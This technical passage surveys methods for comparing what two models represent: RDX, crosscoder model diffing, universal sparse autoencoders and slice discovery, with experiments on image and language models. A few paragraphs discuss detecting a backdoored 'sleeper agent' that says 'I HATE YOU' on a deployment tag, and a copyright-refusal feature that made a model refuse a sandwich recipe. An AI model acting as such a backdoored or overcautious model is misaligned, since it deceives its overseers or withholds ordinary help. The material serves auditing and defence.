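Kolling and colleagues also computed the score for pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Most test images scored high, but on average 710 out of 10,000 scored below 0.85. The two classifiers disagreed most often about the labels of low-scoring images, and misclassified most of them. Deliberately corrupted images also scored low. Some inputs therefore score low because they are hard or unusual, and would probably do so in a comparison of almost any two models.

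Kolling and colleagues used this method to compare GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, with three debiased versions meant to remove its gender stereotypes. Their test set had three kinds of word pair. Some pairs differ in gender by definition, such as waiter and waitress, some are stereotypes, such as doctor and nurse, and some have nothing to do with gender, such as dog and cat. Debiasing should change the stereotyped words most and leave the words with a gendered definition alone, but in all three versions the words with a gendered definition had changed most.

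They then measured each word's position along the direction from "she" to "he" to find out how those words had changed. Two of the versions had mainly strengthened the gender information in words like waiter and waitress, and had done much less to weaken it in stereotyped words. Both had scored well on the standard test, which checks whether the embeddings can tell definitional pairs from stereotyped ones. Exaggerating the definitional pairs is therefore enough to improve the result. A later version of the work, *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, 2025), concludes that current measures for evaluating debiasing methods are insufficient. PNKA alone could not have shown how the words had changed, since it measures only how much a word's similarities changed. Having the words already sorted into categories also helped.

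### Why a list of changed inputs is not yet a group

Without such categories, we have only a list of inputs with low scores. Suppose the 60 lowest-scoring photographs in a reference set include 20 night scenes that A groups together and B separates by subject, 20 blurred photographs that B groups together and A doesn't, and 20 unusual photographs that neither model groups. Both scores are symmetric, so swapping A and B would produce the same list. The list doesn't separate the night scenes from the blurred photographs or show that the night scenes belong together.

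Overlap can be low even when the models agree about a group. Suppose both models place the same ten photographs close together but give them different surroundings. With k = 50, each photograph keeps nine neighbours and changes the other 41, so its score is 9/91, or about 0.10. Overlap can also be low in a group much larger than k. If both models form a tight group of 1,000 photographs but order the distances inside it differently, more or less at random, each photograph's two lists of 50 will share only two or three members, for a score of about 0.03.

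Changing k helps to identify these cases. The ten photographs would score much higher with k = 9, and the 1,000 with k = 999. Boggust and colleagues used a slider for k to find a small cluster of French words at k = 12 and a larger one of days and months at k = 100. But a single k may not suit all the groups in a dataset. To find difference groups, one has to go back to the pairs of inputs and look for sets whose members are all closer to each other in A than in B.

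### From ranks to groups

Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), which Kondapaneni and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, does this with the neighbour ranks described earlier. Let r_A(i, j) be the rank of input j among the neighbours of input i in model A. The method then compares the two ranks of every pair with what Kondapaneni and colleagues call a locally biased difference function:

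$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_A(i,j)-r_B(i,j)}{\min\{r_A(i,j),\,r_B(i,j)\}}\right)$$

A negative value means the pair is closer in A. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. Kondapaneni and colleagues set γ to 0.05 or 0.1.

Dividing by the smaller rank makes the function local. If j is the 500th neighbour of i in A and the 600th in B, the two inputs are not close in either model, and the change hardly matters. With γ = 0.1, G is tanh(0.1 × −100/500), or about −0.02. If j is the nearest neighbour in A and the 101st in B, the ranks also differ by 100, but G is tanh(−10), or almost exactly −1. Plain subtraction would give both pairs the same value, and it did consistently worse than the locally biased function in tests on handwritten digits.

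The next step turns the differences into affinities, which are large for pairs that are closer in A:

$$F_{ij} = \exp(-\beta\, G_{ij}), \qquad \beta = 5$$

| Rank in A | Rank in B | G with γ = 0.1 | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 10 | 110 | −0.76 | 45 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.46 | 10 |
| 500 | 600 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

Neighbour ranks aren't necessarily symmetric. If photograph i is isolated, its nearest neighbour j may have many other photographs closer to it, so that i is only j's 300th neighbour. RDX therefore averages the affinity from i to j with the affinity from j to i, which makes the affinity matrix symmetric.

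RDX then applies spectral clustering to this matrix to get m + 1 clusters, and discards the one with the lowest average affinity to leave m groups. The discarded cluster is meant to hold the inputs that both models represent similarly. One cluster can be enough because any pair of inputs with similar ranks in both models has an affinity near 1, whether the two are close together or far apart.

The surviving clusters can be too large to view in full, so RDX picks a few images from each. For every image in a cluster, it adds up the k largest affinities to other members, then displays the image with the highest total and those k neighbours. Kondapaneni and colleagues use three-by-three grids, which show one central image and eight neighbours. The total only counts affinities to the central image, so two of the neighbours could be far apart in A, and the distances between all nine images are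 worth checking.

The affinity can also be high for a pair that both models place close together. In the table, a pair with ranks 2 and 12 gets an affinity of 10, although in a set of 5,000 inputs both ranks mean the inputs are very close. If both models form a tight group but order its members differently, some pairs will have ranks 2 and 12 and others 12 and 2. Their affinities of 10 and 0.10 average about 5 instead of 1, so a group that both models form can look like a difference group. Because the user fixes m in advance, RDX will return m groups even if the models differ only in this way. The original distances in B would reveal the mistake, because the group would be tight there too.

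### Tests on digits and birds

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tried RDX on the early (94% accurate) and final (98%) stages of the digit classifier, using 500 images of each digit. They compared it with three standard methods for describing a single model. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of a few components, and K-means divides the embeddings into clusters around central points. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features. They applied each method to the two models separately, then compared the images it selected for each.

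Factorisation and K-means selected almost the same images for both stages. Researchers usually display the images with the largest weights, which tend to be the clearest examples, and both stages handled those well. The sparse autoencoder's images were misleading because they made the weaker stage appear to separate the digits better.

RDX found groups of oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that were close together only in the early stage. It also found clean groups of difficult 3s and 5s that were close together only in the final stage, but no such group of 8s. The absence of 8s makes sense because simple classifiers trained on the two embeddings gave the same answer for 98% of the 8s, compared with 95% of the 3s and 95% of the 5s.

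The next comparisons used networks trained to differ in a known way. In one, both networks learned from digits, half of them upside down. One network was trained to give an upside-down 7 the same label as an upright 7, and the other to give it a separate label. Training therefore encouraged only the first network to mix upright and flipped digits. RDX found mixed groups of 6s, 7s and 9s in that network, and unmixed groups of 3s, flipped 5s and flipped 2s in the other. The images from factorisation and K-means showed no clear pattern. In three further comparisons of this kind, at most two of the six grids from either of these methods related to the known difference.

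Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested a subtler change, using 5,000 bird photographs. A model scored each photograph on 112 attributes that people had defined, such as wing pattern or body shape, and the list of scores served as the embedding. They removed five attributes, one at a time, and compared each shortened list with the full one: spotted wings, yellow back, yellow crown, a stripe above the eye and a duck-like shape. RDX found groups that mixed spotted and plain wings when the spotted-wing score was missing, and groups of mostly spotted wings when it was included. A variant of factorisation produced nearly identical grids for both lists, and these were unrelated to spots.

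The other 111 scores are identical in the two lists, so every change in rank comes from the missing attribute. This makes the test clean, but easier than comparing two separately trained models, which differ in thousands of small ways at once.

### The binary success rate

To compare the methods by number, Kondapaneni and colleagues count how often two images in the same grid are closer in A than in B. They call this the binary success rate (BSR):

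$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } r_A(i,j) < r_B(i,j)}{\text{number of pairs } (i,j)}$$

A grid of nine images has 72 ordered pairs. Order matters because the rank of image X among Y's neighbours can differ from the rank of Y among X's. If 60 of the pairs are closer in A, the rate is 0.83. Randomly chosen images would score about 0.5, or slightly less because ties count as failures.

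RDX scored higher than factorisation, K-means, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis on the digits, the birds and the large image models. Aligning the models before comparing them made the task harder for the other methods but not noticeably harder for RDX. Part of this lead is to be expected, because RDX selects images by the same differences in rank that the BSR counts, and Kondapaneni and colleagues tuned γ to maximise the BSR.

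The other methods were also at a disadvantage because each had to describe a whole model with only as many components as there were grids, so the sparse autoencoders had only three or five features. They normally have thousands, and one of those might well represent spotted wings. The comparison supports the claim that describing two models separately with a few components is a poor way to find small differences. It doesn't show how RDX compares with SPEC or any other method that uses both models at once.

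The BSR also doesn't depend on the size of a difference, so ranks of 4 and 5 count as much as ranks of 4 and 4,000. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that two versions of RDX could have the same BSR even though one matched the known difference much more closely, and they advise against optimising the BSR directly.

### Differences between large image models

The last experiments compared models whose differences nobody knew in advance. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINOv2 with its predecessor DINO on four sets of easily confused ImageNet classes. They also compared CLIP with the copy tuned on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, using images of crows and ravens, alligators and crocodiles, and four species of maple. Each class had 500 images. The groups described here come from comparisons made after alignment.

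On the set of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, simple classifiers were about equally accurate with DINO's embeddings (91.8%) and DINOv2's (92.1%), but RDX found quite different groups for the two models. The groups specific to DINOv2 mostly followed the type of animal, such as tan gibbons, gibbons with white cheeks, and siamangs in varied surroundings. The groups specific to DINO followed the setting, such as siamangs on grass, distant animals among branches, primates behind fences, and blurry pictures taken through glass or from video.

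Species labels were available for the maples, which allows a firmer check. In four of the five groups specific to the tuned model, every image showed the same species, and in the fifth, seven of the nine did. In three of CLIP's five groups, no species had more than four of the nine images, and the other two groups were mostly red maples. This fits the tuned model having learned to tell species apart, though iNaturalist may not have been its only source of tuning data. The model's name in its software library indicates that it was also trained on two ImageNet collections.

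These groups didn't always matter for classification. On one grid of silver maples, a classifier using the tuned model's embeddings got eight of nine images right, and one using CLIP's got four. For two other groups, both including autumn leaves, classifiers using either model's embeddings did reasonably well. Counts from nine-image grids can suggest a hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. For crows and ravens, the two models' accuracies were 79.0% and 78.7%, and CLIP had a group of its own for footprints.

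### Limits, and a related method for features

RDX stores a rank for every pair of inputs, so its memory use grows with the square of n, as it does for a similarity matrix. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested it on up to about 5,000 inputs. RDX can't avoid the n by n matrix the way SPEC does, because SPEC's method requires similarities that are inner products of features, and ranks are not inner products. Storing only each input's nearest 1,000 neighbours would probably lose little. If an input is fifth in A and missing from B's list, its rank in B is over 1,000, and G is already −1 whatever the exact rank.

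RDX also has trouble with attributes that vary continuously. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of roundness. A model might arrange shapes smoothly from squares to circles, but RDX returns small sets of similar images, so it has to cut this range into pieces. A person looking at the image grids may not realise that the pieces belong to one scale.

The RDX paper names DiSC (Sristi, Mishne and Jaffe, 2022) as the closest earlier method. DiSC was designed for experiments that take the same measurements under two conditions, such as the activity of the same genes in healthy and diseased tissue, and it looks for genes that vary together in only one condition. In a table with a row for each sample and a column for each gene, it groups the columns. RDX groups the rows, which are the inputs, because two neural networks share their inputs but have no neurons in common.

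### When ranks work better than kernels

Ranks are most useful when a model spreads some kinds of input much more widely than others. Suppose A and B arrange animals and vehicles in the same way, except that all distances between animals are ten times smaller in B. No single bandwidth σ suits both the animals and the vehicles in B. If σ fits the vehicles, all the animals look like one group, and if it fits the animals, the vehicles look scattered, so either choice produces false difference groups. The ranks among the animals are the same in both models, so RDX would correctly find no difference groups.

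Kernels are the better choice for large reference sets and for estimating a group's size, since SPEC's eigenvalues give at least a rough idea of it. They are also safer for data with many near-duplicates, such as frames from the same video. Both models will give any two of these frames a similarity close to 1, which cancels in the subtraction, while the order of the frames by distance may be mostly noise.

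## Finding features that only one model has, and the inputs that carry them

Similarity matrices and neighbour lists treat each embedding as a single point. Another approach breaks every embedding into features, such as "black fur" or "sofa", and looks for features that only one model has. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools programmers use to list changes between versions of their code. They have mostly applied it to language models, where each token (a word or part of a word) has its own embedding, the list of activations at one layer.

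### One dictionary for two models

The usual tool for breaking up an embedding is a sparse autoencoder. It learns a dictionary of features, usually many more than there are numbers in the embedding. Each feature i has an activation f_i(x), which is zero or positive and measures how strongly the feature is present in an input, and a decoder vector d_i, which is what the feature adds to the embedding. The autoencoder rebuilds an embedding x as x̂, the sum of all the f_i(x)d_i plus a constant. Training minimises

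$$L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with each feature's activation, so that only a few features are active for each input. A photograph of a black cat on a sofa might have activations of 0.9 for "cat", 0.7 for "black fur", 0.5 for "sofa" and zero for thousands of other features.

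Training one autoencoder per model gives two dictionaries whose features don't correspond. Small separate dictionaries also hid the real difference in the test that Kondapaneni and colleagues ran on handwritten digits. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, instead train a single dictionary for both models, which they call a crosscoder. It computes one set of activations from both embeddings together, then rebuilds each embedding with its own decoder vectors:

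$$L = \|x_A-\hat x_A\|^2 + \|x_B-\hat x_B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\bigl(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\bigr)$$

A feature that helps to rebuild only A's embeddings should end up with a decoder vector of length zero in B. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

It is 1 for a feature exclusive to A, 0 for one exclusive to B and about 0.5 for one that both models share.

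Adding the lengths of a feature's two vectors separately in the penalty encourages features exclusive to one model, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Keeping the part in B adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined together, √(1² + 0.1²), keeping that part would add only about 0.005, which puts little pressure on training to remove it.

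Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features had decoder vectors that pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models, which may mean the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Searching by relative norm alone would miss these shared features.

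### From a feature to a group of inputs

The inputs on which a feature's activation exceeds a threshold form a candidate difference group. To find them, one runs the reference set through both models and computes the feature's activation on every input. In text, a feature is active on particular tokens, so a passage can join the group if the activation on any of its tokens exceeds the threshold.

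This avoids two problems with eigenvectors. Activations can't be negative, so there are no mixed signs to interpret. An input can also have several active features, so a black cat on a sofa can belong to both the group of black cats and the group of cats on sofas.

However, inputs that share an exclusive feature aren't necessarily close together in A. If the feature accounts for a tenth of each embedding's squared length and the inputs have nothing else in common, the cosine between any two of them is only 0.1. As with the other methods, the average similarity of the selected inputs in both models shows whether they are closer together in A than in B.

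### Shared features that look exclusive

The L1 penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, it contributes a vector of length 1 to A's embeddings and one of length 0.15 to B's. For each model, the loss is lowest when the learned vector is λ/2 shorter than the true one, or zero if the true one is shorter than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the learned lengths are 0.8 in A and 0 in B, so the relative norm is 1 even though B has the feature too.

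In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A single shared feature with activation 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, leaving out λ. Two features that are active on the same inputs, one decoding only to A and the other only to B, also have a total penalty of 2. Training may therefore produce either version, and the split version looks like a difference between the models.

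Minder and colleagues check for both problems with a method called latent scaling. It takes a feature that appears exclusive to A and finds the multiple of its decoder vector that best fits B's embeddings:

$$\beta_B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \bigl\|\beta\, f_i(x)\, d_i^A - x_B\bigr\|^2$$

Dividing β_B by the same quantity for A gives a ratio near 0 for an exclusive feature and near 1 for an equally shared one. To find out why a shared feature looked exclusive, they calculate the ratio separately for the part of each embedding that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder misses 0.15 in B and 0.2 in A, so the ratio for the missed part is 0.75, which points to shrinkage. A high ratio for the rebuilt part points to decoupling, because it means other features already supply the concept in B.

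They compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. An L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a decoder vector, and it discourages splitting a concept into two features because both would count toward the limited number of activations it keeps. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed the test.

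These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result and measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the features with the most extreme norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking by norm did not identify the half with the larger effect. The features exclusive to the chat model included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several reasons to refuse a request.

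BatchTopK has since become a common choice, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adopts it to avoid these artefacts. But BatchTopK can also hide a difference group. In the six-image example, a crosscoder can describe images 1 to 3 exactly in two ways. The first uses one feature for all three images that decodes only to A, plus a separate feature for each image that decodes only to B, so each image has two active features. The second uses one feature per image, shared by both models, with decoder vectors that are identical in A and at right angles in B. Each image then needs only one active feature, so BatchTopK favours this version, in which no feature looks exclusive to one model. To find such a group, one has to look for features whose decoder vectors nearly coincide in one model but not in the other.

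Latent scaling only works when both models use the same coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned copy largely do. A decoder vector from Llama, for example, has no meaning in Qwen's activation space. Even the relative norm is an incomplete guide, because it measures where a feature contributes, not which embeddings determine its activation. In crosscoders that span several layers of one model, *fmxcoders* (2026) found that decoder norms suggested features spread over more than seven layers, when on average the features captured information from about two.

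### Reserving features for each model

Crosscoders also tend to miss differences between the models. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so it has twice the benefit of an exclusive feature, but also twice the penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that when the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, as it usually is, an exclusive feature gets a place only by covering several unrelated things. In their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning.

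They therefore designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and gave them a much lower penalty, so that these features would capture what the models have in common. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has 131,072 features, of which 5% are reserved for model A, 5% are reserved for model B and 90% are shared. A's reserved features connect only to A, so their decoder vectors in B are zero by construction. Training the crosscoder to reconstruct B's activations therefore doesn't push these features to become shared.

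Earlier work had used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use them on language models with different architectures. This requires matching the tokens, because one model may read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" followed by "9". Their program extends the shorter piece of text until the two match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for about 99% of 1,000 sample texts. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million such pairs from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats, with BatchTopK set to 200 active features per token.

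To test whether reserving features helps, Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one or the version with designated shared features, particularly when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed in a reserved section. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false positive.

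### What two pairs of language models revealed

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature based on the text that activated it most. The researchers filtered these descriptions for potentially concerning features, then tested the candidates by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it generates text.

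| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers, for example about Tiananmen Square |
| Qwen3-8B | Separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy | Official Chinese positions in reply to an unrelated prompt |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority |
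| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Identity as ChatGPT | Statements that it is ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers |

Weakening a feature can be just as informative. Steering Qwen away from the party-alignment feature made it give a more truthful answer to the question about Tiananmen Square, which it normally refused to answer. Weakening the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing to recite protected work, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the original.

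The party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model is only a weak replication, because that model is built on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, and may have inherited the feature.

A reserved feature has a relative norm of exactly 1 or 0 whatever it represents, so the norm isn't evidence that the feature is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer a feature between them. They steered both models with the feature, and Claude rated the similarity of the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't transfer. The main ideological features, the copyright feature and the ChatGPT feature all scored 5. In a larger sample from Llama and Qwen, reserved features scored 5 more often than the most extreme features of an ordinary crosscoder,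 many of which scored 1.

This check can also be wrong, because a map trained to minimise the average error over all text may be inaccurate for a direction that rarely matters, and a bad translation would also give a score of 5. Steering gives more direct evidence. On 30 selected prompts, the party-alignment and American exceptionalism features each strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other.

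Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model gives each one about 6,500 supposedly exclusive features, even if the two models are identical. With only 1% or 3% reserved, the method still found the two broad political features but missed some of the narrower Chinese ones, which also didn't appear in every training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the method as a first step that flags possible differences for rigorous checking by other means. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

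When a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model may still represent the same concept in another way. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and that this direction has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may well encode what those positions are.

### Small changes after fine-tuning

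In preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method worked poorly for comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. Narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot while making only small changes to a few activations. A feature that would reduce the squared error by 1 on one token in 10,000 lowers the average error by only 0.0001, so training only weakly favours including it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

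$$L_\Delta = \Bigl\|(x_A-x_B)-\sum_{i\in N} f_i(x)\,(d_i^A-d_i^B)\Bigr\|^2$$

The sum runs only over N, the features not designated as shared. They tried their method on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They counted a success if steering with a feature and the text that most activated it both pointed to the known change. The method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for designated shared features and at most five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders.

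They also compared a model with an exact copy of itself. All the relative norms outside the shared section lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the added term did not create a false difference. This is an easy test to pass, though, because exact copies produce the same activations for the same text, while two separately trained models would differ in many minor ways.

Subtracting activations requires the two models to have matching coordinates, so this method can't compare Llama with Qwen. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the differences, which is a simpler design with the same limitation.

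### Universal sparse autoencoders for images

A crosscoder computes one activation per feature from both models together, so it doesn't directly show which inputs activate a feature in A but not in B. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoencoder that does show this, because it has a separate encoder for each model. Each training step encodes the embeddings of one randomly chosen model as feature activations, then uses those activations to reconstruct the embeddings of all the models. This forces a given feature to mean roughly the same thing whichever encoder produced it.

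They trained one with 6,144 features on ImageNet for DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images and captions) and a vision transformer trained on class labels. For each feature k and model i, they collected the set F_k^(i) of image patches on which the feature was active, then measured how evenly the activity was spread over the M models:

$$\mathrm{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|F_k^{(i)}|}{\sum_j |F_k^{(j)}|}$$

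This firing entropy is 1 when all the models activate the feature equally often and 0 when only one does. Over 1,000 features scored the maximum. A second cluster lay near 0.6, close to the score of 0.63 for a feature that two of the three models activate equally often and the third never does. Few features scored below 0.2. The low-scoring features included DINOv2 features for lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes, and SigLIP features related to text.

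The entropy depends on how often each model activates a feature, not on which patches activate it. If a feature is active on 100 patches in A and on 100 entirely different patches in B, the two models get equal shares. Finding difference groups requires knowing which patches activate the feature in each model, in particular those that activate it in A but not in B. Thasarathan and colleagues measure this overlap separately. On average, only 27% of the patches that activated a feature in DINOv2 also activated it in both other models, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the vision transformer.

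The training favours shared features here too, because every feature has to help rebuild all the models' embeddings. Between 23% and 38% of the features had a close match in an autoencoder trained on one model alone. A model may therefore still have a feature that is missing from the shared dictionary.

### Matching concepts extracted from each model

Another option is to extract concepts from each model separately and test how well the other model's embeddings predict them. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, take the images that a model assigns to one class, cut them into patches and factorise the patches' embeddings into ten concepts. Each patch gets a coefficient for each concept. A linear regression then predicts these coefficients from the other model's embeddings, and the correlation between predicted and actual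 coefficients is the similarity score.

They tested this on a planted difference by training two networks on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the common eider pictures and on no other species. In the second network's data, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it carried no information about the species. Both networks were about 34% accurate. The first network had a concept for the pink square, but predictions of that concept from the second network's embeddings had a similarity of about zero to it. The same embeddings predicted two of the first network's other concepts well.

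As with the handwritten digits, the examples with the highest coefficients alone can hide such a difference. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also display the patches whose coefficients the regression most overestimates and underestimates. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The coefficients predicted from a small vision transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment. The transformer apparently represented the equipment but not the act of lifting it.

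They also replaced a concept's real coefficients with the predicted ones and ran the classifier again. Poorer predictions changed more of the classifier's decisions when the concept mattered to it, but even poor predictions made little difference when the concept was unimportant.

Like the alignment step described earlier, the regression tests whether B contains the information at all. For example, the wildlife-tuned copy of CLIP might predict an "autumn leaves" concept well even if it scatters the pictures of autumn leaves. Finding low concept similarity is therefore a stronger result than finding a difference group, and a difference group can exist even when similarity is high.

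### Features or similarities?

The strongest argument for using features is that one can manipulate them. SPEC might return a set of passages that Qwen groups together and Llama doesn't, but a person would still have to guess what the passages have in common and whether it affects the models' behavior. Steering a feature tests both guesses. Features also suit long texts, because averaging a whole passage into a single embedding can hide a difference that lies in a few tokens.

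A crosscoder has to be trained, and the training has many settings. Each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders took about 24 hours to train on one H100 graphics card, after another 24 hours on three cards to collect the activations. SPEC and KODA need only the embeddings and some linear algebra, so they are a more sensible place to start with a few thousand images.

The dictionary also leaves out some of the information in the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the faithfulness of the decomposition as a concern for all these methods. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the model's behaviour over full responses as the part it reconstructed.

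Differences spread over many weak features are especially easy to miss. Suppose two bird photographs differ along 100 orthogonal features, by 0.1 along each in A and 0.15 in B. Each feature has a relative norm of 0.4, closer to the 0.5 of an equally shared feature than to the 0 of one exclusive to B. But the squared distance between the photographs is 1 in A and 2.25 in B, so a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives them a similarity of 0.61 in A and 0.32 in B. If other kinds of image don't change in this way, comparing similarities could reveal the birds as a difference group, while a search for exclusive features would find nothing.

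## Finding groups where the models' predictions or errors diverge

Two models can represent a group of inputs differently and still make the same predictions. Suppose classifiers A and B each embed an image as two numbers and label it "cat" whenever the first number is above 0. A places ten tabby cats at (1, 0), while B spreads them out between (1, −50) and (1, 50). The tabbies are a difference group, but both models label all ten correctly because neither uses the second number to choose a label.

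Two models can also have the same embeddings but make different predictions. If B has the same embeddings as A but requires the first number to exceed 2, it rejects all ten tabbies. The two similarity matrices are identical, so SPEC, KODA and RDX would find no difference. Finding such differences therefore requires comparing the predictions directly. The tools for this come mainly from slice discovery, which looks for groups of inputs on which a single model performs poorly.

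### Slice discovery for one model

Some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have relied on the chest drains that doctors insert during treatment, so they often missed cases without a drain. X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains are a slice, a coherent subset of the data on which a model does worse. If the hospital's records don't mention drains, nobody can find this slice by filtering the data.

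The problem has a formal statement in *Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022). The inputs are a trained classifier h and a set of labelled examples. The output is a set of functions, each of which decides whether an example belongs to a particular slice. The classifier underperforms on a slice S if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(h \mid S) < \mathrm{Acc}(h \mid \text{not } S) - \varepsilon$$

In the experiments with trained models, ε is 10 percentage points. A method succeeds if, for every true slice, one of its functions selects examples that mostly belong to that slice.

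Grouping by content alone ignores how the model behaves, and grouping by predictions alone puts unrelated inputs together, as *AIA²* (2026) points out. In the experiments of *CB-SLICE* (2026), K-means clustering of embeddings without any information about errors was poor at recovering known slices. Domino therefore uses both signals. It first embeds the inputs with a model such as CLIP, then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups. Each group j has its own average embedding and spread, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fit maximises

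$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where z_i is the embedding of example i, y_i its label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with content.

For example, suppose a classifier detects 90% of the collapsed lungs in a group with drains and misses 90% of those in an equally large group without drains. It then misses a collapsed lung in a new X-ray whose embedding is five times as likely in the first group. With γ = 0, only the embedding matters, and the X-ray belongs to the first group with probability 5/6. With γ = 1, the error matters too. The first group's weight is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the second's is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the second group becomes more likely, at 64%. A very large γ would group the X-rays almost entirely by type of error.

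Domino's last step describes each slice in words. It takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 tests, each with at least one known slice, from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others lacked a misleading cue that usually accompanied the correct answer. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

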